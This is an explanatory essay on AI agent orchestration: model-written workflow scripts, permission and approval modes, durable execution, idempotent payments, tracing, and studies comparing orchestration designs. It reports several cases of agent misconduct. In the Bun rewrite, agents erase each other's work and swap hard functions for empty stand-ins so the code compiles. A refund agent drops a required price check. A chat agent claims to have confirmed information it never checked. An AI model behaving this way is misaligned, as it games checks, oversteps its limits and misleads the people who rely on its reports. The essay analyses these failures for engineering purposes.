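A log also records the change without stopping it. A person could review a new version of Hu's graph before the harness runs it, whereas a rewritten to-do list takes effect immediately. A developer could borrow the rule from Anthropic's coding harness and forbid the agent to delete items. But if the order record shows that the customer has already been refunded, the agent should delete "pay," and a ban on deletions would make it more likely to pay her twice. The developer would have to require the agent to keep the comparison but let it delete the payment, which means deciding part of the plan in advance.

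## The case for having the model write the plan as a program

A model can also write its plan as a program and have other software run it. The model still works out the steps for each job, so no developer has to write the control flow. But once the program starts, the model can't drop a step the way the refund agent dropped the price check from its to-do list.

Anthropic added this option to Claude Code in May 2026 and calls it dynamic workflows. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons not to plan and carry out a big job in one long context. The model may declare the job done too early, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favor its own findings when it checks them. It gradually loses track of the original goal, especially after compaction. A workflow gives each piece of the job to a separate subagent with a fresh context. These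 reasons match what other developers report, but Anthropic gives no failure rates.

Other developers have built similar systems. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* lets a model write and run JavaScript that coordinates its tool calls. In OpenAI's Codex, however, the agent manages its subagents itself. Teknium copied Anthropic's design into Nous Research's Hermes Agent, and in *Dynamic Workflow* considers moving the plan out of the context more important than running more subagents. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) goes further and removes the fixed agent loop, so the model's program also determines when to call the model next.

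### Who determines the next step

Claude Code offers several ways to split up a job. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, compares them by who holds the plan:

| | Subagents | Agent team | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the next step | Claude, turn by turn | A lead agent, turn by turn | The script |
| Where intermediate results go | Claude's context | A shared task list | The script's variables |
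| Usual scale | A few tasks per turn | A handful of long-running sessions | Dozens to hundreds of agents |
| After an interruption | The turn starts again | The other agents keep running | The run can resume in the same session |

### A script that checks refunds

Suppose the online shop wants to check its 200 November refunds for the kind of mistake that sent a customer $48,213. Claude might write this script:

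```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'check-refunds',
  description: 'Find refunds larger than the price paid',
}

const list = await agent('Find the order numbers of all November refunds.',
  { schema: ORDER_NUMBERS })

const checks = await pipeline(list.orders, order =>
  agent(`Look up order ${order}. Return the price paid and the refund.`,
    { schema: AMOUNTS }))

return checks.filter(Boolean).filter(c => c.refund > c.price)
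```

ORDER_NUMBERS and AMOUNTS stand for descriptions of the output format each subagent must use. Each call to agent() starts one subagent, which receives only the prompt in that call. The first subagent returns the list of order numbers. The pipeline() call then starts a subagent for every order, up to 16 at a time by default, and collects the amounts. The last line is ordinary code that discards empty results and keeps every refund larger than the price paid. Only this final list enters Claude's context.

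A pipeline can have several stages, and each order moves to the next stage as soon as it is ready. A third function, parallel(), runs a batch of agents and waits for all of them to finish. It suits a step that needs every result at once, such as removing duplicates.

Qi and colleagues object to model-written plans because the model samples the plan and may include mistakes. This objection applies here too, but the model samples the sequence of steps once, before anything runs, instead of at every turn. A correct script never skips an order, and a person can check the script before it runs.

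However, each subagent still runs its own agent loop, so it picks its own tools and can misread what it finds. If the first subagent returns only 190 order numbers, the script will check 190 orders and finish normally.

In *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, an Anthropic tutorial that shares its title with the documentation, Tuggle and Chan (2026) had Claude check ten claims in an invented company's investor update against four source files. Claude wrote a 152-line script in which one agent extracted the claims, a separate agent checked each claim, a "skeptic" agent challenged each confirmed claim, and a final agent wrote the report. The run took 2.5 minutes and cost $3.29, or about 33 cents per claim.

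Tuggle and Chan had already spelled out those four stages in their prompt, so the example is better evidence of Claude's ability to turn a plan into code than of its ability to devise one. They also think most tasks need only a single agent, and recommend ordinary subagents when the lead agent should adapt the plan as results come in. A script can branch on a result or loop until it finds nothing new, but if the results call for a change Claude didn't foresee, Claude has to read them and write another script.

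### Approving the plan

Before a run, Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and offer to start, cancel or display the full script. The user can also open the script in an editor. Whether any of this happens depends on the permission mode, which controls how much Claude Code may do without asking:

- In manual mode, and in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, it asks before every run. The user can waive this for a particular saved workflow.
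- In auto mode, it asks only the first time. After one "yes," later scripts start without approval, including new ones.
- In auto mode with the "ultracode" setting, under which Claude plans a workflow for every substantive task, it doesn't ask even the first time.
- In the mode that bypasses permissions, it never asks. Programs that run Claude Code without a person present also skip the prompt, though their permission rules still apply.

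Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, recommends auto mode for workflows. In that mode, a person may read the first plan and none of the later ones. A user who approves the phases without opening the script has seen only their titles. The subagents' tool calls still go through the usual permission checks. For actions such as payments, these checks seem more important than the approval prompt.

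Once the script is running, the user can watch, pause or stop it, but the script can't prompt the user for input. The run pauses by itself only if an agent needs permission for a tool or reaches a usage limit. If an employee must approve refunds before the shop pays them, the shop needs one workflow to set the amounts and another to pay them. LangGraph can pause a single run for the approval.

Claude Code writes every script to a file, so an engineer can compare it with the script from an earlier run, edit it and ask Claude to relaunch it. The engineer can also save a script as a command and share it with a team, which makes it much like a plan that a developer wrote by hand.

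### Restarting a run

When Claude relaunches a workflow, the runtime goes through the agents in the order they started last time. If an agent finished and its prompt hasn't changed, the runtime returns its saved result without calling the model. This works only if the script makes the same agent() calls each time. A script that put the current time into a prompt would produce a different prompt on every launch, and one that shuffled its list at random would start the agents in a different order. In Claude Code, script calls that read the clock or generate random numbers therefore fail. A script that needs a timestamp has to receive it as input.

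Suppose a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order, and no agent's prompt depends on another's result. Anthropic gives the first and last cases below, and the others follow from its rules:

| What happened | Returned from the saved results | Runs again |
|---|---|---|
| B failed | A | B, C, D |
| The user stopped B alone | A | B, C, D |
| The user stopped the whole run while B was working and the others had finished | A, C, D | B |
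| The user changed C's prompt | A, B | C, D |
| The user changed the order to A, C, B, D | A | C, B, D |

When B fails, C and D run again even if they had finished. This may be a precaution, since C could have used a file that B was supposed to write, and the prompts wouldn't show that. But in the refund check, no order depends on any other. If one of the 200 order checks fails at a random point in the list, a relaunch repeats about 100 of them on average. Under these rules, stopping only a stuck agent can also waste more finished work than stopping the whole run.

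If A, B, C and D each pay a refund and B fails, the relaunch may make C and D pay their customers twice. The payment tool would have to be idempotent (safe to repeat), for example by refusing a second refund on the same order. Restarted agents can also find half-finished work, because Claude Code restarts a stalled agent without the transcript of its first attempt but doesn't undo its changes to files.

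The saved results belong to the session. A user who closes Claude Code can reopen the same session and relaunch the workflow from those results, but in a new session the workflow has to start from the beginning.

### Rewriting Bun

Anthropic's largest published example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

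Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Over 11 days in May, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with about 64 agents at work at the peak. In most workflows, one agent made a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

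Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, but within about two minutes of starting the full run, agents were issuing commands that set aside or erased each other's uncommitted work. Later, after he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Both times he changed the workflow instead of repairing the files by hand. He banned the dangerous commands and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.

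An advantage of having the plan in a script is that one edit changes the instructions for every later agent. But those edits were still rules in a prompt, which a model can break. When tests used up the machine's memory and processes, Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Anthropic first reported that 99.8% of Bun's tests passed and that the new version was not yet in production. Sumner later reported that every test passed before he merged the code, with none skipped or deleted, and that Claude Code had run on the Rust version since June 17. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that it runs on the Rust version.

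Sumner also lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, that got past the tests and the reviewers. In one, an agent translated a Zig check into a similar-looking Rust check. Rust removes that kind of check, and any code inside it, from released versions. This check contained a step the program needed, so the feature worked in testing but broke for users.

The rewrite is strong evidence that workflows can handle a job of this size, but much weaker evidence that they beat an agent loop, since nobody did the same rewrite without them. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks that worked for either language, and few projects have anything like it. Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and largely decided what each one should achieve, so much of the overall plan came from him, while the model's scripts covered the steps within each stage.

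### Independent tests

Two research groups have tested models on the same kind of script. In *DynaFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B functions like Claude Code's and compared how it performed when it answered directly and when it had to write a workflow. They then trained the model on 2,257 workflows written by a stronger model, trained it again on a selection of those workflows, and retested it.

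The trained model scored 88.1% with workflows and 77.2% without. But one of the six question sets, HotpotQA, needed facts from the web, and only the workflows could search for them. Leaving that set out gives a different picture:

| Accuracy on the other 488 questions | Answering directly | Writing a workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.4% | 73.6% |
| After training | 87.7% | 90.0% |

So workflows made the untrained model clearly worse and the trained one slightly better. Part of the 2.3-point gain may come from tools, because the model could run code only inside a workflow. The share of its scripts that passed one agent's output to another with instructions to use it rose from 12.6% before training to 97.7% after. Writing a good plan as a program therefore seems to be a skill that a model can lack even when it can solve the problems itself. Qwen3.5-27B is much weaker than the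 models behind Claude Code, so its losses before training probably don't carry over to them.

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as managers of a fixed group of subagents. Each model could delegate one task at a time or write a workflow. The best, Claude Fable 5, completed 74.4% of the 258 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used workflows 112 times and GPT-5.4 only 13 times, yet they completed similar shares of the tasks, 65.5% and 63.2%. Because the models chose when to use workflows, this comparison can't show what the workflows contributed.

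Every model also gave its subagents access to far more than they needed. By the benchmark's measure, subagents opened fewer than half of the files they were allowed to read in all 12 cases. Someone approving a script would therefore have to check what each agent can access as well as the order of the steps.

### Readable scripts with bad plans

A script can be easy to read, run exactly as written and still contain a bad plan. The 2,257 workflows that Li and colleagues used for training had all led to correct answers. Another language model then read each script for three kinds of fault:

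- It gave the subagents an unsupported claim as if it were established.
- It steered a checker towards the expected answer.
- It failed to pass on information that a later agent needed.

The screening removed more than two-thirds of the scripts, leaving 712. The screening model surely made some mistakes, but a correct answer still seems to be poor evidence of a sound plan.

The instructions for Tuggle and Chan's fact-check contain a fault of this kind. They define a claim as "contradicted" if a source conflicts with it and "unverifiable" if no source covers it. But if the skeptic finds that a source doesn't support a confirmed claim, the verdict changes to "contradicted." For example, suppose the draft says the number of customers "grew" to 12,400, and the survey gives that number but no earlier one. If the skeptic objects, the report will say that the sources contradict the claim, when they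 only fail to prove it. A script that follows the instructions will make this mistake every time.

The refund script has a fault too. If a subagent hits an API error it can't recover from, its result comes back empty, and the script's last line discards empty results. If that happened to the subagent checking order 48213, the script would report no problem with the $48,213 refund. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation also discards empty results. For an audit, the script should also return a list of the orders it failed to check.

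## The case for recording every step, whoever makes the plan

A fourth group of engineers would let either code or a model choose the steps, as long as ordinary software saves each step's result in storage that survives a crash. They call this durable execution.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) argues for recording every step, using the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. The agent gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. In that time its process may restart, calls to suppliers may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all. The supplier may also ask a question or raise the price, so developers can't write out the whole path beforehand, and the model has to choose what to do next. But a server restart shouldn't cause it to order the parts a second time.

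Poly (2026), in *Durable Execution*, says agents were the main reason the method spread in 2025, when AWS, Cloudflare and Vercel released their own versions. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* (October 2026) describes adding the method to existing coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Many advocates sell such systems, and they argue more from how the mechanism works than from measured results.

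### How a run survives a crash

A durable program separates ordinary code, which decides what happens in what order, from steps that touch the outside world, such as model calls and payments. For an agent, the ordinary code can be the agent loop itself:

```python
while True:
    reply = step(call_model, context)
    if reply.tool_call is None:
        return reply.text
    result = step(run_tool, reply.tool_call)
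    context = context + [reply, result]
```

Here step() stands for a function that runs a step and stores its result. The model still picks every tool.

Temporal makes widely used software for durable execution. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order through a crash, and an agent run would go the same way:

1. The program reaches a step and requests it. A separate service adds the request to the run's event history, a log in a database that only ever grows.
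2. The step runs, and the service adds its result to the history.
3. The process running the program dies. After a time limit, 10 seconds by default, the service schedules the work again.
4. A process starts the program from the first line, with the original input.
5. Whenever the program requests a step that has a stored result, it gets that result and the step doesn't run again.
6. Once the program has passed the last stored result, its requests go out for real and the run continues.

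The crash erases the program's variables, but step 5 rebuilds them, including the agent's context. An agent that crashes on its 31st turn recovers its first 30 turns without any new model calls.

Claude Code's workflows recover similarly within one session, while LangGraph relies on checkpoints. Van Dongen (2026) argues in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* that such checkpoints guarantee much less than long-running agents need. The post comes from Restate, which sells durable execution.

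### Why the program must be deterministic

Write x for the run's input, r_i for the result of step i, and F for the code between the steps. The program's next request is then

c_t = F(x, r_1, …, r_{t−1})

If F always gives the same output for the same inputs, a replay makes the same requests in the same order. This works even when a model chose the steps, because its choices are among the stored results. It stops working if F also depends on something outside the history, such as a random number.

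Temporal gives the example of a program that imports sales data, draws a random number, waits four hours if the number is 50 or more, and then runs a report. In the original run the number is 84, so the program waits. The process then crashes. During the replay the program draws 14, so it requests the report at the point where the recorded history shows a wait. Temporal can't match the request with the history, and the replay stops. By default Temporal treats this as a temporary fault and keeps retrying, so the run is stuck until someone fixes the code or a retry happens to draw 50 or more.

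The remedy is to draw the number inside a step, which puts it in the history. In its documentation, the French AI company Mistral gives the same advice about reading the clock. Model calls belong in steps for the same reason.

### When the code changes during a run

A run that waits three weeks for a delivery will often outlast the version of the code it started on. Cadence's *Workflow Non-deterministic errors* describes a run that is partway through a one-hour wait when a developer deletes the line containing the wait. The replay fails because the history contains a timer that the new code never requests. Adding a step can also make a replay fail. Suppose a refund is waiting for an employee's approval when a developer inserts a fraud check before the approval. After a restart, the new code requests a fraud check where the history shows a request for approval. If the developer had put the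 check after the approval, the waiting run would have continued normally and included the new check.

A Temporal tutorial demonstrates this failure with a research agent. The developer can reset the run to a point before the change, but then loses the results of model calls they have already paid for.

Temporal's *Worker Versioning* describes two ways to avoid the problem. A pinned run finishes on the version it started with, so the company has to keep the old version running. An auto-upgrade run moves to the new code, so the developer has to write patches that keep the old path for old histories. Pinning suits runs that finish before the next release. For runs lasting weeks or years, Temporal's *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* recommends pinning the run but letting it change versions whenever it closes its history and starts a fresh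 one. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* says the feature is intended for uses that include agents that wait a long time for users, but it is still experimental.

Pinning also preserves old bugs. If a developer finds that the refund program doesn't check the amount, every refund that started before the fix will still finish without that check. And a pin covers only the company's own code. The provider may retire the model before the run ends, and the refund policy may change.

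### The refund that goes out twice

Suppose the agent correctly sets the refund on order 48213 at $40, and the process crashes just after the payment service has sent the money. A simplified event history would look like this:

| Event | Stored with it |
|---|---|
| Run started | Request to refund order 48213 |
| Look up order: completed | Price paid: 40 |
| Read policy: completed | Text of the policy |
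| Set amount: completed | 40 |
| Pay: requested | Order 48213, amount 40 |
| *(The money moves, then the process crashes)* | *Nothing* |
| Pay: retried | Order 48213, amount 40 |
| Pay: completed | Confirmation of the second payment |

After the crash, the history is the same as if the process had crashed just before paying. The service retries the payment, and the customer receives $80. The history shows one completed payment, so an engineer won't see the mistake without also checking the payment service's records.

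This is at-least-once execution. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, a step with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once" but may run several times before that. A developer can instead allow only one attempt, which gives at-most-once execution. *What is idempotency?* (Tenzer and Smith, 2024) notes that this can mean zero times, in which case the customer gets nothing.

Repeating a model call does less harm, because no later step had acted on the lost reply. The second call costs money, and its reply may differ from the lost one.

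To make a payment safe to repeat, the program sends it with an idempotency key, a label that identifies the request. The payment service looks the key up in its database. If it has already handled a request with that key, it ignores the new one, so the retry in the table above moves no money.

### Choosing the key

Temporal suggests combining the run ID with the step ID, since both stay the same when the service retries. But an agent can still cause a duplicate payment. Suppose the payment service sends the $40 but its reply never arrives, and the harness reports an error to the model after the last retry. The model may well call the payment tool again. That call is a new step with a new ID, so the payment service treats it as a new request and pays again.

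Continuum's *Idempotency*, from the documentation of another durable execution system, instead shows a key based on the order number, which stays the same in every step and every run. But if the customer returns two items from one order a week apart, the shop's payment service will ignore the second refund.

Tenzer and Smith describe a similar case in which a shopper can't reorder a pair of scissors because the system treats the new order as a duplicate. They recommend creating the key as close as possible to where the request starts. For the refund, the web page would create a key when the customer submits the request, and the harness would attach it to the payment. The model shouldn't write the key, and the key shouldn't include an amount the model chose, because the model might produce a different key or amount on the next attempt.

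If a service doesn't accept keys, a program can check whether the refund exists before paying. But if the first attempt is slow, the second may check before the first has finished and pay again. Putting several actions in one step can also cause repeated payments. If a single step looks up the order, pays, and writes a receipt to a file, and writing the file fails, the orchestration service repeats all three actions. Temporal advises splitting such a step, though this makes the history longer.

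### Undoing a completed step

When a step fails, the program may need to reverse earlier steps that succeeded. A developer can write a compensating action for each step, which is a new step that offsets the original. If the stock agent reserves a delivery slot and places an order but then fails to pay the deposit, the program could cancel the order and release the slot. The event history shows which steps finished and therefore need compensation.

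Tenzer and Smith mention compensating actions as one response when a step that gets only one attempt fails. For payments, the program first has to find out whether the step failed. If the $40 refund never went out and the program reverses it anyway, the customer loses $40. The compensating action can also crash halfway, so it needs its own idempotency key.

Some effects cannot be reversed. The shop can follow a mistaken email with a correction, but the customer has still read the first one. It can ask her to return $48,213, but she may have spent it. In the original refund, every step succeeded, so nothing would have triggered that request.

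### Durable but wrong

Prakash warns that "durable is not the same as correct," as the original refund shows. Once the model has entered 48213 as the amount, the history records that number and every replay returns it. If an ordinary agent had crashed at that point and restarted from the beginning, the model would probably have entered 40, since the slip happens only once in 200 attempts. Durable execution would make sure that the wrong payment went out, so the program still needs to check the amount.

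Prakash leaves several other problems to the design of the harness, including outcomes the agent never sees, text that steers the agent, and changes in the world while the agent waits. Stored results make such changes easy to overlook. Suppose an employee takes three days to approve a refund, and on the second day a colleague refunds the customer over the phone. The history still holds the order record from the first day, and a replay has to return it unchanged. The developer should add a second lookup just before the payment, as a new step with its own result.

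### Event histories and traces

An event history can also serve as a trace for debugging. In DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility*, an engineer reads through an agent's stored steps and finds that badly formatted model output caused a failure. As in LangGraph, the engineer can also start a new run from a completed step.

However, an event history, like a LangGraph checkpoint, may lack the prompt because it records only each step's input and output. If a developer wraps a whole subagent in one step, the history will show only the subagent's assignment and final answer. A crash near the end would also make the subagent start over.

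Companies usually collect a second kind of record for monitoring, and many use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one operation such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name and version, the model and its settings, the number of tokens, the reason the model stopped and any error. Recording the messages and standing instructions is opt-in. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that recording the arguments of tool calls is also opt-in.

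With the default settings, a trace of the faulty refund would therefore show a successful call to the payment tool but not the amount. An engineer could see that the agent ran normally and how many tokens it used, but would learn almost nothing about the error.

| | Event history in Temporal | OpenTelemetry trace with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Recovering a run | Monitoring many runs |
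| Inputs and results of steps | Always | Only errors and summary data |
| Model settings and token counts | Only if a step receives or returns them | Yes, where available |
| Can a company keep only a sample of runs? | Not while they are running | Yes |
| Effect of a missing entry | A step may run again | None on the run |

Sampling traces saves money, but a company that keeps one in 100 at random has only a 1% chance of keeping the trace of any particular failure.

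The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released a version from it by August 21. In December, Holloran found everything there still marked "Development," which means that field names can change. A list of releases from Greptime (2026) shows that one version already renamed the field for the model's provider and a later one added a way to record workflows. An engineer comparing runs from different months may have to search for the same information under two field names.

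Even a field with a stable name can be misleading. The conventions and OpenAI count cached text as input, but Anthropic's count excludes it. Holloran warns that if a developer copies both numbers into a chart, a call to Claude that relies heavily on the cache will look almost free. TinyFish notes that the fields identify the software that ran but not who authorized it to act or within what limits, which is a bigger omission, at least for auditors.

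Still, support is growing. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October for exporting OpenTelemetry traces from its hosted agents and developer tools.

### What the records cost

CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes the output of a coding agent as "a wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to interpret. Event histories grow even faster if the program stores the whole context with every model call. If each turn adds 4 kilobytes of text, or roughly 1,000 tokens, the model's input on turn n is 4n kilobytes, and the inputs of the first n turns total 2n(n + 1) kilobytes.

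Temporal's *Workflow Execution Limits* lists limits of 50 megabytes and 51,200 events for a history. The agent would reach the size limit after about 160 turns but the event limit only after thousands, because each step adds few events. If the program stored each piece of text once and passed later steps a reference to it, 160 turns would take up about 640 kilobytes.

Temporal's *Events and Event History* says that the service terminates a run whose history exceeds the limits. To avoid that, a program can close its history, carry the state it needs into a new one and continue. According to Temporal, the old history can move to cheaper storage. An engineer investigating a long run then has to piece together several histories, and a developer has to decide which state to carry over. If the program leaves out the price paid, for example, a later check can't compare the refund with it.

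Private data is harder to deal with. According to Holloran, OpenTelemetry leaves prompts out by default because they often contain personal information, they can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and the companies that store traces probably control access less strictly than a company controls access to its own database. A durable program can't simply leave the same text out of its history, because a replay needs the results. For a refund, these might include the customer's name, address and complaint.

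The shop could encrypt the history, but engineers would need the key to debug a run. It could also keep the customer's details in its own database and store only a reference in the history. If she asks the shop to delete her data while the refund is waiting for approval, the reference will point to a record that no longer exists. The program would need a way to cancel the refund or finish it without her details.

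## Does outside control of the steps make agents better or worse?

Durable execution works whether code or a model chooses the steps, so developers still have to decide between them. The most directly relevant experiment favors the model. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled customers better with the whole procedure in its prompt than with LangGraph directing it node by node. The finding seems sound for the design tested, but it is much weaker evidence about outside control in general, because the two agents also differed in what they could read.

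### The whole procedure or one node at a time

The experiment covered travel booking, technical support for Zoom and insurance claims. Each procedure was a flowchart, with 14 nodes each for travel and Zoom and 55 for insurance. The conversation could branch at some nodes, called decision hubs.

In one condition, the model had the whole flowchart in its system prompt and inferred its current position from the conversation. In the other, LangGraph kept track of the current node and added only that node's instructions to the prompt. At each hub, LangGraph made an extra model call to choose the branch. A second Claude model played the customer and was given a budget and preferences but not the flowchart. Dennis and colleagues ran 200 conversations per condition in each domain, or 1,200 in all.

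Claude Sonnet then graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including task success, which meant that the agent followed the procedure through to a proper end. A task success score of 3 or less counted as a failure.

| Domain | Design | Failures | Model calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Whole procedure | 11.5% | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
| Travel | LangGraph | 24% | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
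| Zoom | Whole procedure | 0.5% | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| Zoom | LangGraph | 9% | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
| Insurance | Whole procedure | 5% | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |
| Insurance | LangGraph | 17% | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |

Calls, tokens and costs are averages per conversation. Across the three domains, 34 of 600 conversations failed with the whole procedure in the prompt, compared with 100 of 600 under LangGraph. Putting the procedure in the prompt cost 2 to 5 cents more per conversation because every call included the flowchart.

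A Claude judge may prefer text that Claude wrote without a template, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade all the conversations again. Eleven of the 15 differences still significantly favored the whole procedure, and none favored LangGraph. But the whole procedure's lead in naturalness nearly disappeared, and the two designs handled surprises about equally well for Zoom and insurance. Its lead in task success for insurance fell from 0.36 points to 0.17.

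The failure rates come from the first judge, whose instructions said that "most competent conversations deserve a 3 or 4," so a competent conversation could count as a failure. The second judge makes the direction of the result fairly convincing, but the exact rates are less reliable.

### What else changed

Dennis and colleagues changed both what kept track of the steps and how much of the procedure the model could read when it wrote a reply, so their design doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration, although they say it does. They attribute much of the damage to the second change, arguing that a model that sees only one node's instructions writes replies that make sense locally but don't fit the whole conversation. A developer could fix that while keeping LangGraph by adding the flowchart to every node's prompt, but the study didn't test this version. Even the insurance flowchart takes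 up only about 4,000 tokens.

A model also chose the branches in both conditions, so a model made the routing errors behind many of LangGraph's failures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a graph like the refund one, where code chooses the branch.

A follow-up by the same group, *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason to suspect this particular orchestrator. In it, a model with only 3 billion parameters handled the travel task under an orchestrator that also supplied instructions and routing at every turn. The small model failed in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 24% for Sonnet 4.5 under LangGraph and 11.5% for Sonnet 4.5 with the whole procedure. Its average score for task success was the lowest of the three, since it rarely got top marks. Still, if orchestration itself caused the failures, the small model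 shouldn't fail less often than a far larger one without an orchestrator.

The simulated customers also added noise. In one published pair of Zoom conversations, both agents told the customer to check the Mac's microphone permissions. One customer replied that the browser lacked permission, which led to a solution. The other replied that Chrome already had it, and the conversation went on without a solution. Dennis and colleagues say the LangGraph agent never found the cause, but it had suggested the same fix as the other agent, and its simulated customer had described a different fault.

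Their travel example has a similar flaw. They blame LangGraph for treating a budget of €2,600 as the total for four people, but the customer had just said it was the total. Such accidents make the examples poor evidence for the proposed explanation, but they should roughly even out over 200 conversations, so they don't invalidate the averages.

### Mandatory checks and diagnosis

Neither agent had any tools. In a sample insurance conversation, the agent with the whole procedure told a customer that it had confirmed his information, although it had no records to consult, and the judge gave it 5 for task success. That may be acceptable in a chat about a claim. The refund agent mainly needs a guarantee that no money moves before something has checked the amount, and the study could not test this because its agents could not move money.

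It also didn't enforce the steps. In one design, the model could skip a step listed in its prompt, and in the other, it could choose a branch that omitted the step. Both designs resemble the refund policy in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which the software gives to the model but doesn't enforce.

Dennis and colleagues could still have counted skipped steps. Their travel procedure requires a destination, dates or a timeframe, the number of travelers and a budget before the agent presents any options. In the sample conversation about Spain, the agent with the whole procedure presented options after the customer said only that the dates were flexible. This may not have broken the rule, since a nine-day trip with flexible dates might count as a timeframe. That agent scored 5 for task success. The LangGraph agent first got the customer to settle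 on late May, but it scored 2 because the booking was never completed. A single grade for the whole conversation can't show how often either agent broke the rule.

They also did not measure how long it takes to find the cause of a failure. They read failed conversations and attributed many of the failures to loops and wrong branches. Under LangGraph, an engineer can look up the current node and see which branch the extra call returned. When the whole procedure is in the prompt, the instructions forbid the model to mention step numbers, so the engineer has to guess from the dialogue which step it was following. A developer could recover some of this information by having the model write the step number in a hidden field, though the number might be wrong.

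This difference can be completely invisible in success rates. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 20 three-step arithmetic problems. It got every answer right whether it planned the steps separately or solved each problem in one go. The planned runs recorded every intermediate result, while the others recorded only 37%. If one of the inputs had been wrong, the planned runs would have been much easier to check.

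### A computer-use agent in 15 steps

Qi and colleagues, who want code to control the steps, have a result that seems to point the other way. It comes from *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop, in which scripts check whether the agent did the job. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 86.8% with a limit of 15 steps. The same model's entry on the official leaderboard scored 72.1% with a limit of 100. They credit the gain to running the loop in code, but the two entries differed in several other ways:

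| | Qi and colleagues' agent | Leaderboard entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Chrome, operating system and multi-app tasks | All types of task |
| One step | A model call to check the last action, another to plan, then an action | One pass through the usual loop |
| Commands and files | Available through a "general" action | No coding actions |
| Help with the screen | Element detector, text recognition, stored images of buttons and menus | No added framework |

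The choice of tasks doesn't explain the gap, because the leaderboard entry averages about 70% on the same three types of task, weighted by the number of tasks. However, *GUI Agent Harness* (Fzkuji, 2026), the documentation for Qi and colleagues' agent, reports that 10 of the 101 multi-app tasks were left out for lack of login credentials.

The step limits aren't comparable either. The "general" action hands the work to a model that can run commands and edit files, so one step may replace dozens of clicks. The stored images also carry over between sessions, and the harness can reuse sequences of actions that worked before.

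The Chrome part of the result also seems to predate the design it is supposed to support. The paper reports a Chrome score of 93.5%, the same score that Fzkuji's news log lists on March 23, 2026. According to the log, the team rebuilt the agent around program-controlled steps on April 7.

Other harnesses have also raised this model's score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Sonnet 4.6 at 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, which allows coding actions. Steel's leaderboard lists it at 78.5% with Anthropic's revised harness. These scores are 6 to 9 points above the entry Qi and colleagues chose. Improving the model also raised scores, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% with no added framework.

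The model in Qi and colleagues' agent still picks each action and decides when the task is done. The code only makes it repeat a fixed cycle of looking at the screen, checking the last action, planning and acting. The agent's score may be good evidence that the compulsory check and better tools help, but it doesn't show that code should choose the steps.

### Training the procedure into the model

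In their follow-up, Dennis and colleagues removed the written procedure. They sampled paths through each flowchart, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a conversation along each path, and trained small models on the results. The travel model has 3 billion parameters and the other two have 8 billion each. When a customer arrives, the model gets only a short prompt saying, for example, that it is a travel booking assistant. It learned the procedure from about 1,900 to 6,300 conversations, depending on the domain.

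The first judge's scores put the 8-billion-parameter models at 87% to 98% of the quality of Sonnet 4.5, which had the whole procedure in its prompt. These averages understate the gap. On Zoom support, the small model failed in 22 of 200 conversations, while Sonnet 4.5 failed in one. GPT-4.1 also rated the trained models below LangGraph on task success in all three domains.

Dennis and colleagues estimate that the small models cost between 1/128 and 1/462 as much to run as the whole-procedure design, assuming that a rented processor handles many conversations at once. The 1/128 figure seems to overstate the savings slightly, because it uses $0.133 for a travel conversation that cost $0.103 in the first paper. With the earlier price, the ratio would be about 1/100, which would still save a lot of money for a company that handles thousands of conversations a day.

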